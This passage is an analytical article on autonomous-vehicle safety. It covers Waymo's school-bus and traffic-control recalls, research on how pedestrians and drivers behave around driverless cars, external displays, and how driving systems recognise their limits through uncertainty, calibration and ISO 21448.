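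Waymo explained the fault in a December recall filing, which NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The fault came from a bad interaction between an older feature that keeps the car from holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses, and a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. The new method arrived in a release dated 20 August 2025 and reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

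The failure went like this:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for the bus.
2. The new prediction method indicated that the car might be in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
3. The older feature responded by having the car move on, so as to clear the way.
4. The car drove past the bus with the lights still flashing or the arm still out.

The bus had stopped to let children on or off, but the software treated it as a vehicle that was blocked from moving. A person might briefly make the same mistake with a city bus, but a school bus's lights and stop arm rule it out, and the law requires drivers to wait even if they are in the way.

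The cars made a wrong prediction and also put a courtesy, getting out of the way, ahead of a legal duty, staying put for a school bus. Nothing in the filing suggests that they failed to see the buses. The update reversed those priorities and made other changes to how the cars behave near school buses.

Waymo noticed the problem through its own monitoring as well as complaints. Its engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in the number of buses its cars had passed. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

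The older feature had been on the road for some time without this effect, which appeared only after the update changed the predictions the feature acted on. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, warned that if the failures were new, the miles driven by earlier software had been a poor guide to how the cars would behave around school buses, and the filing supports his warning.

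The filing doesn't explain everything. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported that Atlanta's schools had counted six cases since May, three months before the release that Waymo blames. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs school transport in Austin, told School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the cars treated a bus like a stop sign, and that some passed without stopping. Waymo's explanation fits the cars that stopped and then went, but it doesn't explain well why others never stopped.

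### After the repair

Waymo told the Austin school district on 5 November 2025 that the software updates were in place. The district counted five more violations by 20 November, when it replied. Some of these may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, which took until 17 November to reach the whole fleet. But Waymo's cars in Austin had received a 20th citation by 1 December, and the district said this one came after the update was complete (CBS News (2025)).

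In early December Hafezizadeh lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and the company spent four hours testing two of its cars there. Two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the total was 24.

These numbers are weak evidence of some improvement. In its November letter the district put the rate at 1.5 violations a week (Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*). There were four violations between 1 December and the middle of January, a period of about four and a half school weeks, allowing for the holidays. At the old rate nearly seven would be expected, and four or fewer would happen by chance about one time in five.

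At least one of the later cases had a different immediate cause. On 12 January the car stopped for the bus and asked a remote worker about it, and the worker gave the wrong answer. NHTSA had already asked Waymo, in a letter sent on 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), what part remote assistance plays when a car meets a stopped bus and who decides that the car may proceed.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, to examine whether a recall worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as writing that "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the remedy. The query could lead NHTSA to demand another recall, but it is not a finding that the repair failed. The total number of incidents is confidential and does not appear in the public summary, according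 to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

Most of the incidents came after the repair, but that period was about four times as long. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, and roughly 36 school weeks passed between the repair and the query. NHTSA doesn't give the exact share of incidents that came after the repair. If it was 60%, a figure chosen only for illustration, and all the others fell within those nine weeks, the weekly rate dropped by about 60%. A repair that leaves more than a third of the violations in place still falls short of what a recall is meant to do.

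Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* adds that the company welcomed further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time.

Violations do not always lead to citations. Waymo's filing lists a first event, also on 22 September 2025, that drew no citation. Koopman notes that the reports come mainly from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, whereas in Atlanta somebody has to see the violation happen. The months since March also include the summer holidays.

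Still, the claim is informative if it is complete. At January's pace of roughly one a week, Austin alone would have had about 20 violations in the school weeks between March and November. If the cameras were running and the cars were still driving at bus times, zero violations would mean that the later changes worked where the first repair had not.

### Do human drivers pass fewer buses?

Human drivers often pass stopped school buses. In Austin, where 519 buses have had cameras since 2024, Hafezizadeh said the number of violations has fallen from 10,000 to 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025) that the November updates had brought the company's cars "to a level better than human drivers". Koopman roughly estimates that the cars' record has been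 perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers.

Much of the gap may come from the choice of human benchmark. A 2025 survey by the state directors of school transport, cited by School Bus Fleet, put illegal passes in the United States at about 39.3 million a year. With around half a million buses and 180 school days, that is one pass per bus every two or three days. Austin's cameras record one per bus about every 13 school days. The same company would look nearly six times better against the national estimate than against Austin's figure. The recall filing mentions that Waymo's safety board looked at human rates, but it doesn't give them.

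Austin's figure is the fairer comparison for Waymo's cars there, because the same cameras catch both them and human drivers. From August to mid-January, about half a school year, human drivers in Austin would have passed stopped buses about 3,500 times. Waymo's cars passed them 24 times, or about once for every 150 passes by human drivers. Waymo's cars were as good as people only if they made up at least about one in 150 of the cars that came up to a stopped bus.

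This is unlikely. A Waymo drives about 1,000 miles a week by NHTSA's figures. If the district's streets carry half a million ordinary cars that each drive about 220 miles a week, Waymo would have needed around 750 cars in Austin to match the human violation rate. Its whole American fleet was about 3,000 then, with most of it probably in California and Phoenix. With 200 cars in Austin, its violation rate would be nearly four times the human one, and with 75 it would be ten times. Robotaxis may meet more buses per mile than other cars do because they work in busy areas, which would bring the ratio down. Koopman's figure may be too high, but Waymo's rate was probably higher than the human one that autumn.

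In its December letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo's answer would replace most of this guesswork.

A driving system that passes a stopped school bus may also be less dangerous than a person who does. Many drivers who pass a bus have presumably not noticed it, so they aren't looking for children either. Waymo argues in the filing that its sensors and collision avoidance worked normally while its cars drove past. That is a fair point for a child in plain view, but working sensors help less when the child is still hidden by the bus, and a bus hides a child at least as well as the SUV in Santa Monica did. The district said that in one of the Austin cases, a student had just crossed in front of the Waymo car and was still in the road when the car moved.

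The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the problem was solved. Waymo refused, telling the district it disagreed about the risk. The best argument for refusing is that most of its passengers would have travelled in human-driven cars instead, which have far more injury crashes per mile. A reader commenting on Koopman's post made a similar case, asking whether worse behaviour in rare situations is acceptable if fewer people die overall.

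Waymo had options besides those two, though. Koopman suggests putting a safety driver in the cars, or routing them away from buses, whose positions some districts publish through tracking apps. Either would have kept most of the benefit. He also argues that a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost her licence, while Texas took no visible action against Waymo. The comparison is slightly unfair, because those violations were spread over a fleet that drives far more than any one person. But the licence system is based on the idea that repeated violations reveal something lasting about a driver, and that is truer of a fleet running one program than of a group of separate drivers.

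### Officers and hand signals

A driver who meets a police officer directing traffic has to obey the officer instead of the lights. To do this, a driving system must pick out the officer from other people standing in or near the road and read the gesture. Because an officer often holds back one lane while waving another through, the system must also work out whom the gesture is for, and then remember the instruction.

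On 8 May 2026 a Waymo car failed to keep obeying a police officer's stop signal after it lost sight of the officer (TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*). Police were directing traffic by hand at a junction, and the car stopped at the line when signalled. Crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car moved off, although nobody had waved it on, and collided with another vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction.

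Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* summarises Waymo's analysis, which found that the system did not reliably retain an officer's command once something hid the officer for a while. A human driver doesn't think an order has lapsed when a truck blocks her view of the officer. Uber's software had a similar weakness in Tempe, where it discarded Herzberg's past positions whenever it reclassified her.

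Holding the order for ever isn't right either, since officers leave and lights come back on. Suppose an officer changes the flow at unpredictable moments, every 30 seconds on average. The chance that the order has changed while the officer was hidden for t seconds is

1 − e^(−t/30)

which is about 15% after five seconds and 86% after a minute. After five seconds the car should clearly stay where it is. After a minute the old order tells it little, and if it can't see the officer by then it has to edge forward for a better view or get help.

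Waymo began sending out a repair in mid-September, four months after the crash (AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026)). The update reached the last cars on 6 November, and the recall of 4,488 vehicles followed on 19 November (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Waymo says this was the only collision the fault caused. Bus cameras allow a rough comparison with human drivers in Austin, but there is no similar record of how often people misread an officer.

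Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, for cars that entered closed freeway lanes. Eight did so between 1 October and 6 November. According to Tiền Phong, they failed to recognise lanes closed with cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. Waymo restricted the system on 6 November, but three more cars drove into a marked work zone three days later. Waymo had no permanent fix when it filed the recall, so it kept its cars off freeways.

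The software doesn't yet have a good response to some orders. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer, or if an officer's detour leads onto a freeway the car isn't allowed to use. A human driver would simply take the freeway. A Waymo would have to either disobey the officer or leave its operating domain, and its engineers have to decide which in advance.

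## How people behave towards a car they know has no driver

People may treat a car differently once they know it has no driver. They might step out in front of it more readily if they trust it to stop, or hang back if they doubt that it has detected them. On a busy street, people stepping out could bring a driverless car to a standstill.

### Experiments with a hidden driver

Researchers began studying how people behave around driverless cars before any driverless taxis were in service, by disguising the driver as a seat. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid the driver in a costume of wire mesh and papier-mâché under an ordinary seat cover. The driver looked out through black see-through cloth and steered from the bottom of the wheel. The team fitted the car with prop sensors and stickers labelling it autonomous. They drove it out of a car park at Stanford University,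 across a pavement where pedestrians have priority, just as somebody was about to cross, and also round a traffic circle full of cyclists.

In one study, researchers filmed 67 people encountering a car whose driver was hidden, and interviewed 30 of them. Of the 30, 24 had noticed that the car seemed to have no driver and 26 believed it was driving itself. Nearly everyone went in front of it as usual. Only two of the 67 walked around it, both on a day when the driver was deliberately approaching faster, stopping later and then briefly starting again. One person was annoyed by this but said a human driver would have annoyed them far more.

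The experiment shows that a missing driver doesn't frighten people off, but it can't show that they behave as they would towards an ordinary car, because the team didn't film one for comparison. Li, Currano and colleagues (2020), in *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, included an ordinary car when they used the method in the Netherlands, where they observed 130 people. Groups looked at the seemingly driverless car for longer than people on their own did, while with a normal car the groups looked for less time. The missing driver therefore changed how long people looked, though this may only reflect curiosity.

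Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *On face value*, ran the largest of these experiments, on the University of Nottingham campus, with a researcher in the back seat posing as a passenger. They filmed 520 pedestrians at four crossing places, three of them zebra crossings. All but four walked in front of the car, and over 80% kept walking at the same pace. Of the 64 people who answered a survey, 33 thought the car was driving itself, 20 weren't sure and 11 thought it wasn't.

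About 12% of the Nottingham pedestrians made a hand gesture, roughly double the share who gestured at human drivers in Leeds, Athens and Munich. Three quarters of the gestures appeared to be thanks. Some of these people may have believed the car had a driver, and others probably waved out of habit.

These were mostly first encounters, in daylight, on a campus, with a car that had to give way. A pedestrian at a zebra crossing gains little by being pushy, and nobody can learn from one encounter that a car will always yield.

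*Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) looked at dangerous encounters instead of routine ones and sorted them by who gave way. When the car was moving fast and the pedestrian slowly, the pedestrian gave way in 73.6% of conflicts with automated cars and 77.5% of those with human-driven cars. When the pedestrian was fast and the car slow, the car gave way about 97% of the time for both kinds of car. Pedestrians may have been slightly bolder around automated cars in the first case, but speed mattered far more than the kind of car. The comparison doesn't cover how many people stepped into the road to begin with.

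### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) applies this game to a pedestrian and a car that both want to use a crossing first. The table below gives invented payoffs in seconds, the pedestrian's first. A side that waits loses 5 seconds, and a crash is as bad for each side as losing 100,000 seconds, a little over a day.

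| | Car keeps going | Car gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes | −100,000 / −100,000 | 0 / −5 |
| Pedestrian waits | −5 / 0 | −5 / −5 |

The pedestrian should wait if the car keeps going and go if it gives way. Likewise, the car should keep going if she waits and give way if she goes. Each side's best choice depends on what the other does, so each has to guess. If she knows that the car will always give way, she loses nothing by going and 5 seconds by waiting. She should therefore go every time, and so should the person behind her.

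Millard-Ball argues that pedestrians now wait even where they have priority, because the driver might be drunk or not looking. A driverless car is never drunk or distracted, and it obeys the law, so people can cross "with impunity" if it has room to brake. He imagines a city in 2050 where cars crawl while children play basketball in the street. Planners could fence off the pavements, or accept the change and move drop-offs to the edge of the city centre.

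The standstill could happen, but only where pedestrians are dense. If pedestrians reach a crossing at random, never wait, and each keep the car from passing for 6 seconds, the formula for a car waiting to join a main road gives the car's average delay at that one crossing. The delay is about 2 seconds with one pedestrian every 10 seconds, 13 seconds with one every 3 seconds, and 74 seconds with one every 1.5 seconds.

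*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) examines how a driverless car could keep people from taking advantage of its caution. In the paper's model, two sides approach each other in small steps, and at each step both choose to go slow or fast. As they get closer, each becomes more likely to slow down. As soon as one slows and the other doesn't, the faster one goes first. If each side can judge the other only by its position, the best strategy for both must include some chance of letting a collision happen. A car that would never let a collision happen therefore gains nothing by threatening one.

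No operator could defend a policy of refusing to give way, even if its cars did so very rarely. Suppose each of Waymo's roughly 500,000 weekly rides includes two contested crossings, and the car refuses to give way at one in 200,000 of them. Waymo's cars would then deliberately drive at somebody about five times a week.

A milder penalty would also work if it came more often. Researchers have suggested mounting a small water pistol on the car. A more practical suggestion is to let the car come uncomfortably close to people without touching them.

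Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested the model with 27 volunteers, who each crossed 20 times in front of a real self-driving vehicle. It moved at 0.2 metres per second, about half a mile an hour, and the volunteers had to take tiny steps to match. Pedestrians won 57% of the contests. That figure is weak evidence of how people behave on real streets, because the researchers moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contests close.

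The volunteers behaved as though a crash would be no worse than losing 3 seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that nobody feared injury at that speed, that the volunteers knew a researcher on board could stop the vehicle, and that they may have been avoiding getting close to the vehicle as well as being hit by it. The researcher made three emergency stops. The volunteers involved all said they had been deliberately testing the researcher and would have been less aggressive if nobody could have cut the power. These few volunteers, who were sure the vehicle would stop, behaved as Millard-Ball predicted.

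### Is the pedestrian really sure?

The argument needs near certainty. In the table, going is worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below

5 / 100,000 = 1 in 20,000

and the threshold moves with how bad she thinks a crash would be. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a human driver fails to stop for one in 1,000 people who step out, and a driverless car for one in 100,000.

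| Cost of a crash to her | She goes if the chance of no stop is below | Human driver | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds | 1 in 200 | goes | goes |
| 100,000 seconds | 1 in 20,000 | waits | goes |
| 10 million seconds | 1 in 2 million | waits | waits |

Only the person in the middle row of the table changes her behaviour. Soni and Fox expect people in real traffic to consider a collision as bad as a delay of millions of seconds, which would make most of them wait for both. But a pedestrian can put one foot in the road, see whether the car slows, and step back if it doesn't, so she can test the car at much less risk than the table implies.

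In a similar model, from *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), the pedestrian moves first and the car responds. Once she is in the road, braking is the best response for any driver that has seen her, human or not. So driverless and human-driven cars differ mainly in how sure she can be that the car has seen her and will brake.

Pedestrians can treat driverless cars differently only if they can tell which cars are driverless. Millard-Ball questioned whether they could, according to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*, and nearly a third of the people surveyed in Nottingham weren't sure. A Waymo's sensors make it easier to recognise, and people in San Francisco see Waymos every day, so they probably have less trouble telling now.

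A pedestrian may doubt that a driverless car has noticed her. In a two-day field study in Switzerland, run by the research institute Empa, many people looked for eye contact with somebody in control of the vehicle. Swisstech's *How people on foot react to automated vehicles* reports that older pedestrians were especially likely to do this and were more afraid of the technology, while younger ones were confident or unimpressed. At Stanford, some people who walked in front of the car said afterwards that they had kept an eye on it.

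Habit and courtesy also keep people from exploiting driverless cars. People who have waited for cars all their lives don't recalculate the best response at each kerb, and the Nottingham pedestrians who waved their thanks weren't trying to exploit the car.

In California, the state with the most robotaxis, the law does little to deter pedestrians from stepping in front of a driverless car. Since 2023, police there have been able to stop someone for jaywalking only if there was an immediate danger of a collision, and that danger seldom arises if the car reliably stops.

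Soni and Fox give the best evidence for Millard-Ball's forecast. They write that pedestrians quickly learn they can push in front of a robot that always stops, and cite a video analysis of automated transport vehicles by Madigan and colleagues (2019). Habits formed around human drivers may fade once most cars on a street are driverless. No city is near that yet, so the fact that robotaxis still get through San Francisco is only weak evidence against the forecast.

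### Human drivers around driverless cars

A driver can also take advantage of a driverless car by pulling out into a smaller gap in front of it, trusting it to brake. This saves more time in heavier traffic. On a main road with 900 cars an hour, a driver who accepts a 3-second gap instead of a 5-second one waits about 1.5 seconds on average instead of 5. With 1,800 cars an hour, the average wait is 4 seconds instead of 17. These figures assume that every car on the main road is driverless. If only a few are, the driver saves much less time.

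Crash reports don't normally record whether the other driver had recognised the car as automated, so we can't use them to find out how often that knowledge affects what drivers do. Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, used a language model to extract data from 970 reports that companies had filed in California. In 27.4% of them, somebody had run into the back of a stopped automated car. The driver behind might have assumed that the car would move off, or might have been looking at a phone. The reports' average score for completeness was 0.97 out of 1 on the broad outline of each crash, but only 0.48 on the finer detail of who did what.

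Other vehicles rear-end Waymo's cars less often per mile than they rear-end human-driven ones, which doesn't suggest that drivers often bully them from behind. Crash rates are a poor measure of how often drivers cut in front, because there is no crash to report if the Waymo brakes in time. Waymo's move towards more assertive driving should reduce the temptation to take advantage of its cars, as long as other drivers notice the change.

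### Blocking, cones and fire

The best-known attacks on robotaxis had little to do with saving time. In the two years to the end of 2018, people in Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at Waymo's test vans and slashed a tyre, and a man pointed a revolver at one of the vans. Those vans had a person at the wheel, so people can be hostile to a self-driving car even when someone is in the driver's seat.

In July 2023 activists in San Francisco found that a traffic cone on the bonnet immobilised a driverless car, and they spread the trick online to protest against the expansion of driverless taxi services. On 10 February 2024 a crowd celebrating the Lunar New Year in the city's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo and set it on fire. In June 2025 people burned several more in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids.

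The game of chicken explains these cases badly, because the people involved wanted a protest or some excitement and didn't care who went first. But the car's caution still plays a part. A human driver would remove the cone, drive off or shout, and anyone thinking of stopping her car has to allow for that, whereas a driverless car stays where it is. It also films the people around it, which should deter people who are alone more than people in a crowd.

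A driverless car's caution can also work against its passenger. In autumn 2024 two men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo and asked the woman inside for her phone number, while the car waited for them to move. Software that let a car push past people blocking it would help her, but it would be dangerous if it mistook a child for a man blocking the road. Calling the police through remote assistance is slower but safer.

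Milder testing is probably more common. Large and colleagues cite earlier hidden-driver studies in which some pedestrians played with the car to see what its sensors could detect, and others were aggressive towards it. Most people will lose interest in testing the cars once the novelty wears off.

### Displays on the outside of the car

If people hesitate because they aren't sure the car has seen them, the car could signal that it has. Engineers have proposed dozens of external displays, including strips of light and pairs of eyes, but researchers disagree about whether any is needed.

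The Nottingham team compared three displays with no display. One showed a face with eyes that moved from side to side. When somebody was waiting, the face smiled and a speech bubble said "I am giving way". Another showed a picture of a car with the words "giving way". The third was a light above the windscreen that moved like an eye and blinked when the car was yielding.

| Display | Found the message clear | Trusted it | Average glance at the car |
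|---|---|---|---|
| Face and speech bubble | 15 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 2.9 seconds |
| Car picture and text | 14 of 23 | 16 of 23 | 2.3 seconds |
| Blinking light | at most 3 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 1.9 seconds |
| None | – | – | 1.9 seconds |

Large and colleagues conclude that people want explicit signals and that a humanlike design has advantages. When asked what a future driverless car should communicate, most people named gestures, lights, sounds or similar signals.

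The pedestrians' behaviour suggests the opposite. Nearly all of them crossed in front of the car whichever display it had, and also when it had none. Of the 43 who had been waiting to cross, only 17 noticed the display before deciding, and ten said that it had influenced them. When asked what had mattered most, people mainly named the car's speed and distance. They also took about a second longer to cross when the car displayed a face than when it had no display. This could be harmless curiosity, but it kept them in the road longer.

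*The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) argues that a driverless car's movement is enough of a signal to pedestrians. The study used a car with a hidden driver and no display, which drove in everyday traffic. Every pedestrian still crossed in front of it, some without noticing that it seemed to have no driver.

However, the Nottingham car always gave way and braked gently, so people could already tell from its movement that it was yielding, and a display had little to add. A display might help more when people can't tell from the car's movement what it will do, for instance when the car and a pedestrian have both stopped and each is waiting for the other. A test of displays would be more useful if it created that deadlock on purpose.

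Designers meant the blinking light to show that the car was giving way, but 15 of the 18 people who rated it found it unclear. Words are clearer, but only to people who can see the display and read the language. If two people stand at opposite kerbs, both may think "giving way" is meant for them, even though the car has detected only one of them.

Trusting a driverless car's display too much is more dangerous than trusting it too little, because a pedestrian may cross without checking the road. "Giving way" describes only the car showing the message, and a car in the next lane may not be stopping. Most researchers therefore want the display to show what the car is doing, not tell people to cross. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers likewise should not wave pedestrians across.

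People will trust driverless cars on very little evidence. In Nottingham, 37 of the 43 people waiting to cross said they trusted the car to stop, although most had probably never met one like it, and it was in fact driven by a man disguised as a car seat. At Stanford, one pedestrian reasoned that a car without a driver makes no human errors, but the Uber and Cruise crashes show that such a car can make errors of its own.

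Whether trust in displays grows or fades with use is harder to study, because each person usually encounters a hidden-driver car only once. Colley, Kornmüller and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Effects of External Communication of Automated Vehicles*, had people in Germany and the United States encounter the displays repeatedly, but in virtual reality and in a web browser, where a wrong guess could not get them hit by a car.

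### Should a driverless car carry a label?

A label, such as a sign or a light of an agreed colour, is simpler than a display because it would tell people only that the car is driving itself.

The strongest argument for labelling self-driving cars applies to those that look ordinary. A robotaxi with an empty front seat is easy to identify, but a car that drives itself while its owner reads in the driver's seat is not. Rothenbücher and colleagues worried that pedestrians would think the person in that seat was driving. Someone might make eye contact with that person, take it as permission to cross, and step out even though the car had not signalled that it would yield. People arguably also have a right to know when they are sharing the road with a self-driving car, since they didn't choose to.

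Opponents say that labelling a car as driverless invites the bullying Millard-Ball described, because people would no longer be deterred by the possibility that a human is driving. A label may also shift responsibility to pedestrians, since after a crash a company could argue that the pedestrian had seen the sign and should have taken more care.

There is little evidence that labelling a car as self-driving changes how people behave towards it. In a 2018 hidden-driver experiment by Palmeiro and colleagues, the smallest gap people would accept before crossing and the stress they reported did not differ significantly between a car with a "self-driving" sign and an ordinary one. In an online study by Li and colleagues, which showed videos to 101 people, noticing that the driver was missing was the only significant predictor of believing the car was autonomous. So a sign probably adds little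 on an empty robotaxi, and people may not believe a sign on a car with somebody in the driver's seat.

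## What it means for a driving system to know its limits

A driver who says she knows her limits may mean that she never drives in snow, or that she notices when she is too tired to go on. She made the rule about snow in advance, but she has to judge her tiredness on the road. A driving system's operating domain, the set of conditions it is designed to drive in, is like her rule about snow. Engineers and regulators set it beforehand, and a car can stay within it without measuring how well it is driving.

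Here, a driving system knows its limits if its software can distinguish, during a drive, the scenes it handles well from those it handles badly, early enough for the car to do something safer. This doesn't require a feeling of doubt, only a signal that is reliably stronger when the system's output is likely to be wrong.

A driving system needs to recognise its limits earlier at higher speeds. With a 0.3-second delay before hard braking, a car needs about 12 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 69 metres from 65 mph. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* points out that a touch of the brakes resolves most confusing situations at city speeds, but on a freeway even asking a remote worker for help is difficult because the answer takes time. A car at 65 mph covers about 290 metres in ten seconds.

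### Approval, ability and awareness

The operating domain can be wider or narrower than the range of scenes in which the software drives well.

| | Software drives well | Software drives badly |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the operating domain | ordinary city traffic | some freeway work zones, until November 2026 |
| Outside the operating domain | probably many streets just past the edge of the service area | a road under deep water |

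A car can usually check whether it is inside its operating domain, because software can look up or measure most of the conditions that define it, such as position, road type and time of day. Weather is harder to check, since a forecast covers a whole district but a single underpass can flood. Nobody has a similar list of the scenes that the software handles badly. If engineers had one, they would fix the software or exclude those scenes.

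Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov, who called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". After the launch, a freeway ramp in Phoenix was an approved type of road in an approved city, even on a night when a construction crew had closed it.

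Regulators mostly see evidence about typical driving. For some systems, draft rules from the California DMV (2025) would count the test miles driven in the operating domain the company describes in its permit application. Those miles show how the software performs on average, which rare scenes hardly affect.

A driverless car's permission to use a road can also change separately from its ability to drive there. In June 2026, Waymo updated its software to handle freeway work zones better, but its cars were still allowed on the same roads as before. In November, California suddenly barred Waymo's cars from freeways, but their ability to drive on them had not changed.

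### Two kinds of uncertainty in one scene

Suppose a car is in the middle lane of a freeway at night. A row of cones runs along the line to its right, with a gap of about 15 metres where somebody has knocked two over. The lane beyond is empty except for a parked lorry with flashing amber lights. A van on the left is drifting towards the car's lane.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or from facts hidden in the scene, and more training data would not remove it. Software trained on a million vans drifting towards the next lane could still be unsure what the next van will do, because some drivers complete the move and others correct it. Training also can't reveal whether a worker is standing behind a parked lorry, where the sensors can't reach.

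Almost any adult could tell by looking whether the right-hand lane is closed. If the software is unsure, it is because its training included few rows of cones with gaps in them, and more examples would help. Uncertainty that comes from what the system has not learned is called epistemic.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?*, argue that the line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model in use. This car can't detect the worker behind the lorry, but a car with a receiver could if workers wore vests that broadcast their position. For one car with one set of sensors, the line is clear enough to be useful.

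Distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty is useful because they call for different responses. If the van may drift over, the car can leave more space, and it can work out how much from the probability that the van will move, as long as that probability is roughly right. With the cones, the probability itself may be worthless. A network that has hardly ever seen such a gap may put 98% on "open lane", rather than 50%, because nearly every empty, well-marked lane in its training was open. A planner that trusts the 98% will leave almost no margin.

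Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of cases in which the system is right. If the software gives a score of 99% to 100,000 lanes and about 99,000 of them are open, it is well calibrated on that group. But the group can hide a bad patch, as in this invented example:

| Lanes scored "99% open" | Number | Actually open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lanes | 99,900 | 98,960 (99.1%) |
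| Lanes beside a gap in a row of cones | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| All | 100,000 | 99,000 (99.0%) |

The software looks perfectly calibrated overall but is wrong about most of the lanes beside a gap. A company that checks calibration only for its driving as a whole would miss the problem.

Good calibration isn't enough to make the software useful either. In the earlier example of people at the kerb, 20 in every 1,000 step out. Software that gave each of them a 2% chance of stepping out would be perfectly calibrated, but it would treat the man about to cross the same as the woman waiting for a bus.

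### Known and unknown hazards

The international standard ISO 21448 (2022), *Safety of the intended functionality*, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken but its design is not good enough for the situation. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a short circuit. The Uber and Cruise crashes would fall mainly under ISO 21448, since neither investigation found that anything in the car had broken.

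The standard sorts scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: for example, stopping at a red light | Area 2: for example, a fault that the company has found and not yet repaired |
| Unknown | Area 4: a scene nobody has listed, which the car handles anyway | Area 3: a scene nobody has listed, which the car handles badly |

A company should shrink area 2 (known hazardous scenes) and area 3 (unknown hazardous scenes) until the remaining risk is acceptable. It can shrink area 2 by changing the design or excluding the scenes from the operating domain. To shrink area 3, it has to search for hazardous scenes through test driving and simulation. Nobody can measure area 3 directly, because a scene leaves it as soon as somebody finds it, so a company can only estimate its size from how often new hazards turn up.

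Freeway work zones show that a hazard can be known in general but not in its specifics. Before the launch, Pierre Kreitmann, a director of software engineering at Waymo, told reporters that construction and police activity can be different on freeways and that collisions there are more severe. Waymo therefore knew that work zones were difficult, but it evidently did not know that its cars would drive past closure signs on ramps in Phoenix. For ISO's purposes, those scenes were still in area 3.

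The four areas also describe what the engineers know, which may differ from what the car can detect. After Waymo investigated the May incidents, its engineers knew that their cars might drive between cones into closed lanes, but the cars would have kept doing it, so the company kept them off freeways. It would be more valuable for a car to detect on its own that a scene was unfamiliar, because that would give it some protection in area 3, where engineers have nothing specific to program against.

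### Three ways to fail at a limit

A driving system may fail to detect a limit, meaning that no signal in its software marks the scene as a problem. It may detect the limit but give something else priority. Or it may act on the signal but change the car's behaviour in a way that doesn't suit the danger.

The crash in Tempe was mainly a failure to notice that Uber's software could not make sense of what was in front of it. The software kept relabelling Elaine Herzberg, which was a fair sign of the problem, but Uber's engineers had not designed anything to treat it as one. In the incidents behind the school bus recall, Waymo's cars detected the buses, but a feature that clears the way for priority vehicles outweighed the duty to wait. In San Francisco, Cruise's software detected that the car had hit something but put the impact on the wrong side, and the car pulled over with a woman underneath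 it.

If a driving system fails to notice a limit, more training examples or better sensors help. If it notices the limit but gives something else more weight, it needs different priorities, and if it responds with the wrong manoeuvre, it needs a new one. A system can only weigh and respond to what it has noticed, so a car that recognises 80% of lane closures will still drive into the other 20%, even if its priorities and responses are perfect.

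### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo says the defect is that, on faster roads, a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects such water. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles.

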